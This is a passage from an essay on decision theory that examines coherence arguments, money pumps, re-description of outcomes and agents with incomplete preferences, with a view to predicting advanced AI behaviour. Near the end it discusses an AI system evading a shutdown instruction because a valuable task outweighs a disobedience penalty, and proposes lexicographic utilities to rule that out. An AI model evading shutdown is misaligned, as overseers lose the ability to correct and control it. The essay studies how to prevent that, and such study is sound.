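If a defender may describe the outcomes in as much detail as necessary, no agent can be a counterexample, but the defender's claim also predicts nothing. Bales concludes that we could infer nothing about what an advanced AI system will do just from learning that it will act as if it maximised expected utility.

Counterexamples are easy to find when outcomes are described coarsely. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells one from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. Offered the big apple and the small one, she takes the small one out of politeness. Her choices form a cycle, but nobody would abandon decision theory because she was polite. Filipović, in *Normative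 Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses finer descriptions as a response to such cases, in which a seemingly rational person appears to violate even a requirement as basic as transitivity.

Some goals are also impossible to state in a coarse outcome space. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at any single moment may not contain enough information to tell whether she has succeeded. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited her if she wanted a few days in Paris.

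Whether a money pump works also depends on the outcome space. The dated fruit trader has spent three pennies on things it values at six, so it has lost nothing. A defender of EU maximisation therefore cannot both call the trader an EU maximiser and use its trades to show why agents should be EU maximisers. The pump works only if the final apple is the same outcome as the first, apart from the missing pennies. Gustafsson's outcomes include everything the agent cares about, so his arguments apply to a particular agent only once someone has settled what that agent cares about.

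The same restriction applies to challengers. A designer whose agent loses money through a cycle of trades could add "and kept to my rule throughout" to the description of the outcome, then claim that the agent got what it wanted. This would answer the money-pump objection, but it would also make the agent an EU maximiser, so it would no longer be a counterexample.

### Reasons for telling outcomes apart

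In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome worried that anyone could make cyclic preferences transitive by redescribing the outcomes, so that transitivity would rule out nothing. Mamou reconstructs his argument. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He says there are really four outcomes, because staying at home makes him look like a coward when the alternative was mountaineering, but not when it was Rome. His ranking from best to worst is then home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering, which is transitive.

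He offers two remedies. The first is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to allow any number of outcomes but require indifference between those that do not differ in such a way. Under either remedy, the fruit trader cannot use the dates to explain away the cycle unless something makes a carrot better at time 2 than at time 3. A trader who wants a banana for breakfast and an apple for the journey home may still appeal to the dates.

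The verdict seems right, but it creates a problem for defenders of expected utility, whose claim is meant to hold whatever the agent wants, because Broome's remedies require a theory of what it is rational to want. Broome intended this. He was arguing against the view, descended from David Hume, that reason can object to combinations of preferences but never to a single one. An AI system might have wants that no human would find reasonable. Grace imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. She sees no inconsistency in it and no internal pressure on it to change. If we ignore the day because Tuesdays are no reason to value a red ball more, we wrongly call the creature incoherent.

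Mamou thinks the Humean has a better answer. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem contains everything relevant to the agent, but doesn't provide a way to check whether a given description does. On this view transitivity still has content because it applies to whatever the agent distinguishes and cares about, which an observer has to find out in some other way. Whether dates matter to the fruit trader then depends on what the trader cares about rather than on a general requirement of reason.

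Philip Pettit holds, as Mamou reports him, that people are moved by the properties of an option rather than by the option as a whole. John, for example, is drawn to an evening at the cinema because he would see a film, but put off because it would disappoint his mother. On this view, two outcomes count as the same if they share the properties that matter to the agent, and we can use everyday psychology to judge which properties those are likely to be. Everyday psychology doesn't include a liking for carrots at exactly the second step. It does include a liking for novelty, which would explain the trades, but a trader that likes novelty should also pay to go round the circle in the opposite direction. Mamou finds Pettit's reliance on everyday psychology unsupported, and it is a poor guide to a machine. Even so, Pettit's view suggests looking at an agent's other choices, because a property that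 matters to the agent, unlike a date chosen to fit the trades, usually affects those too.

James Dreier proposed asking the agent, in this case whether Maurice cares how mountaineering compares with the particular alternative of staying at home. If Maurice had never noticed the cycle in his preferences, or noticed it and did not care, they are irrational after all. As evidence, Dreier would use a choice that can never occur, between mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative to home is Rome. Maurice should prefer staying at home in that situation. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing more than staying at home, and Rome more than skiing, but in Rome she is miserable if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices make as much sense as Maurice's, but nothing in her story implies the preference Dreier looks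 for, so no single hypothetical question will work for every case. For the fruit trader, the obvious question is whether it would give up anything to have its carrot at time 2 rather than time 3.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, doubt that principles of this kind address the real problem. They object that re-descriptions usually save an axiom by leaving it nothing to apply to. In another of Sen's examples, a polite guest takes the middle one of three slices of cake, but takes the smallest when only the two smaller slices are on offer. This violates the rule that an option chosen from a larger menu must still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. If we relabel the slices as "largest", "next to largest" and so on, and include in each outcome what remains for the other person, no option appears on both menus and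 the rule holds vacuously. Adding dates to the descriptions of the fruit saves transitivity in the same way.

Baccelli and Mongin test a re-description by developing it with the ordinary tools of decision theory and checking whether it still reconciles the agent's choices with the axiom they seem to violate. For the Allais paradox, a natural suggestion is that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a worse outcome than merely winning nothing. Baccelli and Mongin develop this suggestion using existing theories of regret and disappointment, and find that it can preserve the axiom or reproduce the Allais choices, but not both. Re-description does better with the Ellsberg paradox, which concerns bets with unknown probabilities, but there it changes the possible states of the world as well as the outcomes. They recommend judging each case separately, which is sensible but gives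 someone proposing a counterexample little guidance in advance.

### Fixed utilities and simple utilities

It is easier to check whether the same utilities work in more than one decision problem. A defender who assigns dated utilities to the fruit trader has to use them again when the offers come later, come in a different order, or involve a fourth fruit. If the trader pays for every lap of the circle, each lap requires three new dated preferences, which the defender can supply only after seeing the trades. Sen's guest doesn't pose this problem, because the defender can predict from her concern for the host that she will take the big apple when she eats alone.

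This requirement would distinguish some proposed agents from utility maximisers. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that someone can care about dogs and diamonds, and make large-scale plans that waste neither, without using one utility function in all contexts. Suppose this person's exchange rate between dogs and diamonds changes with the context, and they don't care about the context for its own sake. Then utilities inferred from their choices in one problem will mispredict their choices in the next, and a defender of expected utility may not fix this by simply adding the context to every outcome.

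Bales suggests another restriction, that advanced systems probably have fairly simple utility functions, either because simple functions are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of Ngo's argument stated the resulting claim more exactly, saying that simple goals and simple beliefs, and not merely a simple policy, will tend to explain the behaviour of highly capable agents. This is an improvement because the claim could be false, but the participant admitted that the usual coherence arguments do not establish it.

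Simplicity counts against describing the fruit trader as a utility maximiser. Its policy fits in one line: with an apple, buy a banana; with a banana, buy a carrot; with a carrot, buy an apple. The dated utilities take longer to write down and cover only one lap. Shah's function can never be a shorter account of the behaviour than the policy, because it contains a complete copy of the policy and an instruction to reward it.

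But a simple policy need not be a sign of incoherence. Many sensible people live by "never lie", which is a short rule but a clumsy utility function. Simplicity also can't tell us what an agent wants if we don't already know how rational it is, as Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The fruit trader might be competent and want dated fruit, or incompetent and want apples, so an observer has to judge claims about its wants and its competence together. Simplicity is more useful for rejecting a re-description that merely copies out the behaviour than for choosing between two that don't.

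### Resources, and a shorter code

Wentworth responds to the claim that every system maximises some utility function by requiring that the objectives be things we already had a reason to care about. Any system makes the best use of some resource if we invent the resource to suit it, but it doesn't follow that every system makes the best use of money, energy, or anything else an agent might need. Even a bacterium swimming in search of food has limited energy, and he expects coherence theorems to yield nontrivial claims about it that could turn out to be wrong.

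By this standard the fruit trader fails, because it ends up with the apple it started with and three pennies fewer. We can tell this without knowing its preferences about carrots. Shah accepted that the relevant resources are often easy to name for a particular system. He objected to drawing conclusions about an agent's behaviour directly from its intelligence, without naming any resources.

But an agent may care how it uses a resource. The traveller to Paris also returns home with less money, and money is a resource. Wentworth himself notes that a powerful agent might produce enormous quantities of resources and then use them inefficiently. A loss of money or energy needs explaining, but it shows a violation only if the agent got nothing else that it wanted.

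Wentworth has also tried to say what maximisation amounts to without starting from an agent's wants. He argues that pushing the world into a small number of states, his suggested mark of a powerful agent, is equivalent to maximising expected utility if we think of it as making the world cheap to describe. The mathematics is short. Take a utility function u over a finite set of outcomes and define

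P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes.

These numbers add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. In an efficient code based on them, an outcome x takes about −log₂ P(x) bits, which equals log₂ Z − u(x). The expected length of the description is therefore log₂ Z minus the expected utility. Since log₂ Z is constant, the action that minimises expected description length also maximises expected utility.

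For example, suppose an apple has a utility of 2 and a banana and a carrot have 1 each. Then Z is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the code uses one bit for an apple and two for either of the others. An agent that keeps its apple produces a world that takes one bit to describe, while a trader that goes round the circle for ever, holding each fruit a third of the time, produces one that takes 1.67 bits on average. The trader does better than the apple-keeper if the code instead uses one bit for the banana and two for each of the others, because keeping the apple then takes two bits and the trader still averages 1.67. But an agent that bought a banana and stopped would need only one bit. Under any code for the three fruits, some agent that settles on a single fruit does at least as well as the trader, because an average of three lengths is never below the shortest of them. The trader ties with that agent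 only when all three lengths are equal, and even then it has paid pennies for trades that didn't shorten the description.

The equivalence doesn't settle which outcomes to use. Someone who chooses the code after watching the trader can assign a very short word to "banana, then carrot, then apple", which is another way of fitting a utility function to behaviour after the fact. Wentworth's further condition, that the agent should be steering things far away in the world, does restrict the choice. It rules out a robot's private sequence of twitches, which has no systematic effect at a distance. Wentworth thinks the result will probably be part of some future theorem, but notes that it doesn't yet involve an agent.

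A reader of Ngo's essay suggested a related limit: treat two histories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our world is likely to care about the difference between them. Nothing is likely to care about the order of a robot's random twitches, so no utility function over these outcomes could single out the order that occurs. Dated carrots would probably stop counting as separate outcomes for the same reason. This makes the claim testable, but it relies on knowing what optimisers tend to care about, which the axioms don't specify.

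### Can observed behaviour ever be incoherent?

Ngo concluded in 2019 that coherence, as the theorems define it, is not a property that real-world behaviour can have or lack. The axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single time, between hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities, whereas people who call behaviour incoherent mean a series of actual choices, made over time with imperfect information. Ngo tried two ways of applying the definition to such choices. If outcomes are complete sequences of states and actions, every series of choices is coherent. If they are momentary states, the definition excludes preferences about how things go over time, such as an author's wish to be read for a thousand years. Even then, the definition can't show that anyone is incoherent, because an agent never returns to exactly the same state. Someone who flies in a circle between three cities comes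 back older and remembers the trip. We ignore such differences because they don't matter to us, but an agent could care about them enormously without violating any axiom.

He recommended giving up formal coherence as a predictor and talking instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. His main point against predictions based on observed behaviour alone seems decisive to me: some judgement about which differences matter has to come from outside the theorem.

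The triviality argument is weaker against a proposed design, because a designer can say what the agent's preferences are, including those between lotteries it will never face. If the agent is a program, an experimenter can also partly get around the problem that its states never recur by saving a copy, restoring it with the same memories, and making it a different series of offers. Wentworth pointed out that the argument loses much of its force once we know what a system would do in other circumstances, and Shah agreed that expected utility is not vacuous in that case.

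Grace's reply to Shah adds that a creature's coherence depends on what it actually prefers and believes, not on whether an observer can make sense of its behaviour. Her example is a program called Assistant-Bot, which offers to buy its user a gym membership at $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally takes a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for a membership without the morning classes it paid extra to get. Perhaps it wanted exactly that sequence. But if it contains separate preferences for having a membership, for having a better one and for saving money, and weighs them differently at each step, then it has a reason of its own to change, even if an observer can describe its behaviour as coherent.

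Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit and talk, while the couple in the other are stuck because one wants the mountains and the other wants the sea. The cars look identical from the street, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and the two couples will probably behave differently later. Grace concedes that it isn't always clear what inside an agent counts as a preference, and that the coherence arguments may not apply to an agent that has none. But any preferences we can inspect inside an agent are evidence about which outcomes it distinguishes, and a defender's preferred description should agree with that evidence.

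### Agents that value what they do

Some designs legitimately include the agent's own acts among the things it values. In May 2026 a contributor to LessWrong argued that such agents can be made as competitive as one likes. For example, if a financial trading system, A, values only profit, a second system can be given a utility of 1 whenever it takes the action A would take in its place, and 0 otherwise. The second system then trades exactly as A does. Its utility can be changed to 1 for copying A when A's choice is legal, 1 for making no trade when A's choice is illegal, and 0 otherwise. It then follows a rule against illegal trades and still has a valid utility function.

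The exact copy matches A's profits, but the law-abiding version forgoes whatever A would have made by breaking the law, after fines. Whether that makes it less competitive depends on the size of that amount and on how competitiveness is measured. The contributor concedes that training a system on results is often easier than training it on the acceptability of its actions, and estimates very roughly that training a profit-seeker and then an imitator with rules would double the cost.

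An agent may also value features of a whole history, such as never having been the first to break an agreement. Or its concerns may be very narrow. A chess program that searches only legal moves will never tamper with its opponent's computer to win, and such programs play far better than any human.

None of these agents is a counterexample to the claim that ideal agents maximise expected utility, because their preferences are complete and consistent, though over histories instead of end states. They do refute the stronger claim that a capable agent must care only about how the world ends up and treat its own conduct purely as a means. Shah's title makes the same distinction, since an agent can satisfy every axiom without pursuing goals in the world in the way people find alarming. People dispute whether Yudkowsky ever held the stronger claim. Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky doesn't intend utilities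 over trajectories, because he treats going in a circle between cities as a mistake, which it is only if trajectories don't matter. A sympathetic commenter thinks Yudkowsky does expect advanced systems to optimise a utility over trajectories, and over computations too.

The copying trader's utility function closely resembles Shah's function for the twitching robot. Both assign 1 to doing what a given policy prescribes. But the trader's builder wrote the function first and made the system to fit it, and the function is short given a description of A. It can also be used to predict what the trader will do in markets nobody has seen yet. The robot's function was written after the twitches and has no use beyond describing them.

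### A rule for re-descriptions

That difference suggests that a re-description is illegitimate if the only evidence that the agent cares about the new distinction comes from the choices the distinction is meant to explain.

To apply this test, the defender writes down the new outcomes and their utilities. The two sides then find a decision problem that wasn't used in writing them and for which the old and new descriptions predict different choices, and they observe what the agent chooses. If the defender can't name such a problem, or the agent does not choose as the new utilities require, the re-description fails and the original violation stands. When the whole design is public and there is nothing left to observe, the defender should have to assign utilities using one group of problems and then correctly predict the agent's choices in another, without copying the answers from its program.

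The traveller passes if she refuses a free flight home from the Paris airport an hour after landing. Maurice passes if he stays at home when he is sure that nobody, including himself, will think he was afraid of the mountain. Grace's creature passes if it refuses to sell a red ball for twelve blue ones on Tuesday and accepts the same offer on Wednesday. The fruit trader passes if it keeps its apple when the offers come a step late, and fails if it starts paying again.

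The rule applies whether or not a want is reasonable, so the claim remains as general as its defenders intended. The rule does not specify how many unseen problems are enough, and two people may still disagree about which differences between problems are too slight to matter. They should settle that before the test. Whichever outcome space passes must then be used for everything else, including judging whether the agent has lost anything by its trades.

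## What must an agent show to count as unexploitable?

Once both sides have agreed on an outcome space, they can check whether an agent's trades lose it anything it cares about. The earliest money pump, from 1955, uses a cycle of three options, and *Money-Pump Arguments* retells it as a meeting between an academic and his dean. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the lower rank. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

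### What makes the test fair

This version proves little, because the academic treats each offer as if it were the last. Even someone whose preferences have no fault can lose money to someone who knows more than they do. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance and that its preferences stay the same throughout. The agent must also be able to reason by backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the last choice, taking this as given at the choice before, and so on back to the start.

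Suppose for simplicity that the first two swaps are free and only the last one, from B back to A, costs $20. Let A− be contract A with $20 less. The academic prefers A− to B, so he knows he would accept the last offer. Swapping C for B would therefore leave him with A−, which he likes less than C. So he takes C, stops there and pays nothing.

The dean can respond by changing the order of his offers. He first asks for $20 to end the meeting, which would leave the academic with A−. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if the academic refuses again, C in exchange for A. The academic would accept the last offer, so refusing B leads to C. He prefers B to C, so he would accept B. Refusing to pay therefore leads to B, and because he prefers A− to B, he pays $20 for a contract he could have kept by refusing all three offers. If small payments never change his preferences,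 a longer series of offers can take more than a million dollars from him in the same way.

How the academic fares depends on how he chooses over time. A myopic agent judges each offer as if there were no others. A naive agent picks a plan that looks best among all those open to it and takes the first step, without asking whether it will stick to the plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices by backward induction and plans around them. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even when it would otherwise choose differently. In a cycle every contract is worse than some other, so a naive or resolute academic needs a rule for picking a plan. One rule that Gustafsson considers permits A, B and C but excludes A−, because A is better than both A− and everything that A− beats.

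| How the academic chooses | Offered C, then B, then A− | Offered A−, then B, then C |
|---|---|---|
| Myopically | Pays $20 | Gets C and pays nothing |
| Naively | May pay $20 | Gets B or C and pays nothing |
| With sophistication | Gets C and pays nothing | Pays $20 |
| Resolutely | Gets the contract he planned for and pays nothing | Gets the contract he planned for and pays nothing |

If the academic looks ahead, he avoids exploitation by one series of offers but becomes exploitable by the other. So a claim that an agent can't be money-pumped means little until its designer specifies how the agent chooses over time.

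Gustafsson argues that an agent can't easily escape the money pump through resolute choice. Suppose the academic has resolved to keep A. At the dean's last offer he can have C for free, and he prefers C. If he refuses, he acts against his own preference at the moment of choice. If adopting the plan changed his preferences, he escaped the pump by giving up his cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show he should do. If he instead cares about keeping to his plans for their own sake, his outcomes include whether he kept to the plan, and that re-description must pass the same test as any other.

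### Forced losses, permitted losses and missed gains

The dean's second series of offers is a forcing money pump because a sophisticated academic's preferences require him to pay. In a non-forcing pump, the agent's preferences permit every losing step but do not require all of them. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) uses this distinction to define two standards. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, which makes it immune to non-forcing pumps too.

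No agent with cyclic preferences can satisfy opportunism, however they choose. In the second series, the academic could end up with A, B or C without paying, and whichever he takes, he could have had another that he prefers. The resolute academic who keeps A pays the dean nothing, but he passes up C, which he prefers to A.

For a similar reason, expected-utility maximisers fail the same standard when the series of offers is infinite. Someone might offer an agent a little more money at each step, for ever. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever it stops, it would have done better to stop one step later. Gustafsson shows that an expected-utility maximiser with foresight won't accept every offer, so it avoids paying for what it could have kept, but it must pass up a sure gain. A fair test of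 opportunism therefore uses only finite series, and Bales makes the same restriction when he discusses AI systems.

### An agent with a preferential gap

The woman in the earlier example has no preference between a career as a doctor and a career as a violinist, and a few hundred dollars either way would not sway her. Let A be a hospital job with a $200 bonus, A− the same job with a $100 bonus, and B an orchestra job with a $100 bonus. She prefers A to A−, and has a preferential gap between B and each hospital job.

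She starts with A. Somebody offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A−. She doesn't prefer A to B, or B to A−, so she can accept both swaps without going against her preferences. If she does, she is back at the hospital with $100 less. If she were indifferent between B and A−, and her preferences were transitive, she would prefer A to B and turn down the first swap.

This pump is non-forcing, since she may also stay at the hospital or stop at the orchestra. Gustafsson doubts that it would appeal to an exploiter, who may end up merely swapping one job for another. But if she tosses a coin at each choice, she has a one-in-four chance of losing $100, and an artificial agent that made thousands of such choices would lose money steadily. So an agent with preferential gaps needs some way of making the choices that its preferences leave open.

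A simple way to do this is to follow Thornley's rule of never taking an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up A for B, the woman may not accept A−, so she keeps the orchestra job.

Thornley also argued that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows all the trades in advance and that it can reason backwards. Suppose it can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It goes on only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. Now suppose the rule required Z because Y was worse than X, even though the agent preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so the agent would have taken X at the start. The same reasoning works with more than three outcomes.

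An agent that doesn't foresee its later options may be unable to follow the rule. It might give up X expecting Y, then find that only things worse than X remain. An EU maximiser can be just as surprised and disappointed, so this is a limitation of the test as much as of the rule.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen generalises the idea, starting from a requirement weaker than transitivity called Suzumura consistency. Under this requirement, no chain of weak preferences may lead from an option back to itself if any link is strict. An agent may therefore prefer A to B and B to C while having a gap between A and C, but may not rank C at least as high as A. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires no more than this, and proposes a rule called Strong Maximality for choosing from a set of options. The agent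 crosses out every option it likes strictly less than another, then any remaining option it ranks equal to one already crossed out.

Suppose the woman ranks a teaching post exactly level with A− but can't compare it with A. No option beats the teaching post directly, but it is still ruled out because it is only as good as A−, which A beats. If her preferences are transitive, this last step changes nothing, because she will already prefer A to the teaching post.

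Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) applies this rule to plans, which specify what the agent will do at every later choice. At each choice, the agent applies Strong Maximality to the plans still open to it, using its present preferences. If several plans survive, it chooses among those that were not already inferior to another plan earlier on.

At the start the woman has three plans: keep A, take B and stay there, or take B and then A−. The last is worse than the first, so she rules it out and follows either of the others. If she takes B, she then chooses between B and A−. Her present preferences allow both, but she keeps B because she has already ruled out the plan that ends in A−. She uses the history only to choose between plans that she finds acceptable now, so DSM, like Thornley's rule, never requires an agent to choose against its preferences.

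Petersen proves separate results for different ways of choosing over time. When the outcomes of its choices are certain, a myopic agent needs only Suzumura consistency and Strong Maximality to be safe from forcing pumps. A forcing pump would have to take the agent round a cycle of weak preferences that includes at least one strict preference, and Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. The two conditions protect the woman from any forced loss, but she could still drift from A to B to A−.

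Naive choice with DSM gives her opportunism. Under certainty, a plan that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable as she carries it out, and any plan she accepts later is one she would have accepted at the start. Intuitively, moving forward removes plans and never adds any, so a plan that nothing beat at the start can't be beaten later. The result extends to uncertainty as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. That condition fails when, for instance, somebody predicts her choices and acts on the prediction. Petersen notes that naive agents with complete preferences face the same restriction.

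Sophisticated choice is harder, because backward induction can't proceed when the agent can't say which of two options it would take later. Petersen uses a procedure from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent supposes in turn that it would take each of the unresolved options, solves the rest of the problem on each supposition, and picks the solution it likes best. This guarantees opportunism with DSM, but not with Strong Maximality alone. The result also holds under uncertainty, including when the probability of an event depends on the agent's later plans, as in a sequential version of Newcomb's problem, where somebody has predicted the agent's choices. Petersen omits the formal proof for resolute agents. There is little to prove, because they never carry out a plan that was inferior when they adopted it.

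These results assume finitely many choices and preferences that stay fixed throughout. Under uncertainty, they also assume precise probabilities and represent the agent by a set of utility functions, so that it prefers one plan to another when the functions agree on that ranking. Such an agent departs from EU maximisation only in having gaps in its preferences, and the results don't show that agents that violate independence are unexploitable. A journal version, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, characterises the most permissive preference-based rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive, according to the abstract on PhilPeople.

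DSM also protects the agent that chose between apples and bananas on Monday and Tuesday. If the agent knows about both days, it compares two-day plans and rules out the wasteful one. But it then chooses as if it had a fixed exchange rate. This raises the worry, known as trammelling, that an agent protected by DSM will gradually come to behave as if it had no gaps in its preferences.

### The case for completeness

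Gustafsson argues that gaps are still irrational. His argument rests on the principle, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. When the woman has the orchestra job and can swap it for A−, the job with the $200 bonus is gone, so the bonus is a sunk cost. She has no preference between the jobs that remain, so it isn't irrational for her to take A−.

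Yet going from A to B to A− is irrational as a whole, since she ends up with A− when she could have kept A, which she prefers. Gustafsson holds that if a series of choices is irrational and the agent's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. The only candidate is the first, giving up A. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later. So the woman shouldn't give up A even if she would then stay with the orchestra. More generally, an agent should never give up a sure thing for a later choice that might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything it prefers.

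This caution protects her from the simple pump but exposes her to another. Let A−− be the hospital job with no bonus and B− the orchestra job with no bonus. She still has a gap between any hospital job and any orchestra job. She holds A and knows that she will get these offers, one at a time, until she accepts one:

1. Give up $100 of the bonus and keep the hospital job (A−).
2. Give up the whole bonus and keep the hospital job (A−−).
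3. Swap the hospital job for the orchestra job with its $100 bonus (B).
4. Swap the hospital job for the orchestra job without a bonus (B−).

At the fourth offer she might keep A or take B−, since she has no preference between them. At the third, refusing B risks leaving her with B− and can't get her anything she prefers to B, so the principle of caution requires her to accept. At the second, she is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and might choose either. At the first, refusing A− risks leaving her with A−− and can't get her anything she prefers to A−, so she must accept. She gives up $100 when she could have refused every offer and kept A. Every step follows from her preferences and the principle of caution, so this is a forcing pump.

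The money pump doesn't work on an agent that follows Thornley's rule. By the fourth offer such an agent has turned down B, so it won't take B−. It also won't take A−− after turning down A−. It can refuse the first offer knowing that it will end up with A or B. The dispute is therefore about Separability, which the rule violates by letting options that are gone affect the choice between the remaining ones. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to follow their plans whenever they don't prefer to deviate. He rejects this requirement because he can't see what would be wrong with deviating when the agent doesn't prefer the plan.

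He may be right that the woman would make no mistake by taking A− once A is no longer available. But an agent can follow a rule that it isn't rationally required to follow, and an engineer can build an agent that always follows it. Gustafsson's principles imply that giving up A is irrational even if the woman is certain that she will stay with the orchestra. It is hard to see why, since she is then exchanging A for B and doesn't prefer A to B. The argument gives some support to the norm for those who accept Separability, but it doesn't show that an agent with preference gaps and a suitable rule will ever lose anything. Bales, who is interested in predicting what AI systems will do, suspects that the completeness pump also works in that setting, but doesn't argue for this.

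Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. So if the money pump against preferential gaps fails, the later arguments apply only to agents whose preferences are already complete.

### Two holidays and fifty dollars

An agent with gaps in its preferences can do badly even when nobody exploits it. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden. You can't compare a safari with a scuba-diving holiday, and adding $50 to one of them doesn't help you decide. On Monday you must put $50 in either box A, which contains the safari tickets, or box B, which contains the scuba tickets. On Tuesday you take one box. Suppose you put the money in box A. On Tuesday you have no preference between the safari with $50 and the scuba holiday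 without it. If you take the scuba holiday, you have passed up $50 that you could have had by putting the money in box B.

Bradley identifies three attractive claims that can't all be true: preferences can be incomplete, an option is permissible if the agent prefers nothing else to it, and it is impermissible to take the box without the money on Tuesday. Hedden seems to give up the third claim, while Bradley gives up the second.

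Bradley's solution separates choosing from picking. Someone who needs a can of soup from a shelf of identical cans has no reason to choose one over another, but has to pick one. Picking between equally good options needs no justification. Bradley argues that some ways of picking between incomparable options are better than others, and that the best way keeps an agent's choices consistent over time. By putting the money in box A, you committed yourself to taking box A, much as someone who asserts a statement is committed to what follows from it, whether or not they have thought it through. On Tuesday you need some way of picking, and you have no reason not to honour the commitment. Similarly, he says, there may be no strong reason to exercise on a given Tuesday, but a policy of exercising regularly is worthwhile.

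Bradley also explains how the problem arises, using all the complete rankings that fit your preferences. On Monday, putting the money with the safari and then going diving is not the best plan on any of these rankings. On Tuesday, once the money is with the safari, diving without it is the best remaining option on some of them, namely those on which it would have been best to put the money in the other box. An agent that consults only its present preferences can't see that, on Monday, every ranking placed another plan above this one.

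This allows the reply to Gustafsson that separability can hold for choosing, where the agent has preferences to go on, while the agent's history still guides its picking. But the reply also shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences needs more than those preferences to avoid losses. Bradley argues for his result only in cases where each acceptable option is best on some complete ranking and preferences don't change, and he leaves a general proof for later. Petersen's theorems supply much of what is missing, but for a different rule.

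### A penny against any risk

Continuity is the axiom for which nobody has found a money pump. A person violates it if they would refuse an extra apple that came with any risk of death, however small.

In Bales's example, such an agent prefers A to B and B to C, the outcome it dreads, and it prefers B to any gamble between A and C. It also prefers A−, which is A with one penny less, to B. Suppose the agent holds a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If it is offered A− in exchange, it accepts however close p is to 1, because it prefers A− to B and B to the gamble. It therefore pays the same penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk of C as it does to avoid a 10 per cent risk.

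Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because there is no guaranteed loss. The agent has bought something it wants, the removal of a risk. Gustafsson comes close to treating it as genuine exploitation. The seller of the protection collects a fixed sum and has only a minute chance of having to supply anything in return. He proposes that rational agents avoid such deals, but allows that this may be less plausible than the principle behind ordinary money pumps. He also concedes that caring infinitely more about one outcome than another might justify this behaviour, if rationality allows such a difference.

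Bales sees no reason to assume that advanced AI systems will avoid paying a fixed price for any reduction in a risk, however small. A system that values wellbeing might do this because it assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. That need not make it easy to exploit. If a stranger asks for £100 and promises infinite value in return, the system has to consider whether the stranger is lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere.

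One rule violates only continuity, yet no sure-loss pump can exploit an agent that follows it. The agent first compares options by their chances of the worst outcome, and considers the next worst only when those chances are equal. In a footnote, Gustafsson reports that this rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, provided that the agent ranks all final outcomes completely and transitively. Violating continuity therefore doesn't prevent an agent from meeting the first of the four conditions for a counterexample.

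But it is a weak counterexample, because an EU maximiser can match the agent's choices in any finite set. An EU maximiser pays a penny to avoid a risk r of C when r times the difference in utility between A and C is more than the utility of a penny. For risks down to 0.01 per cent, a difference worth a little over $100 is enough. For a risk of one in a trillion, the difference has to be worth more than $10 billion. The two agents choose differently only when the risk is too small for the EU maximiser to pay a penny to avoid it, and there will always be smaller risks than those anyone has tested.

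Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that designers should want both kinds of violation. Their case for incomplete preferences concerns how machines learn from people. Companies often train language models by asking a person which of two answers is better, without letting them say that the answers can't be compared. A person who has to choose anyway may choose differently the next time, and a system that assumes complete preferences will then classify those choices as irrational.

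They argue against continuity because they want an AI system to treat evading a shutdown instruction as impermissible, whatever it could achieve. With ordinary utilities, a valuable enough task can outweigh any fixed penalty for disobedience. They therefore use lexicographic utilities, which rank options first by obedience to the instruction and use the task only to break ties. Such utilities are non-Archimedean, meaning that some differences in utility are infinitely larger than others.

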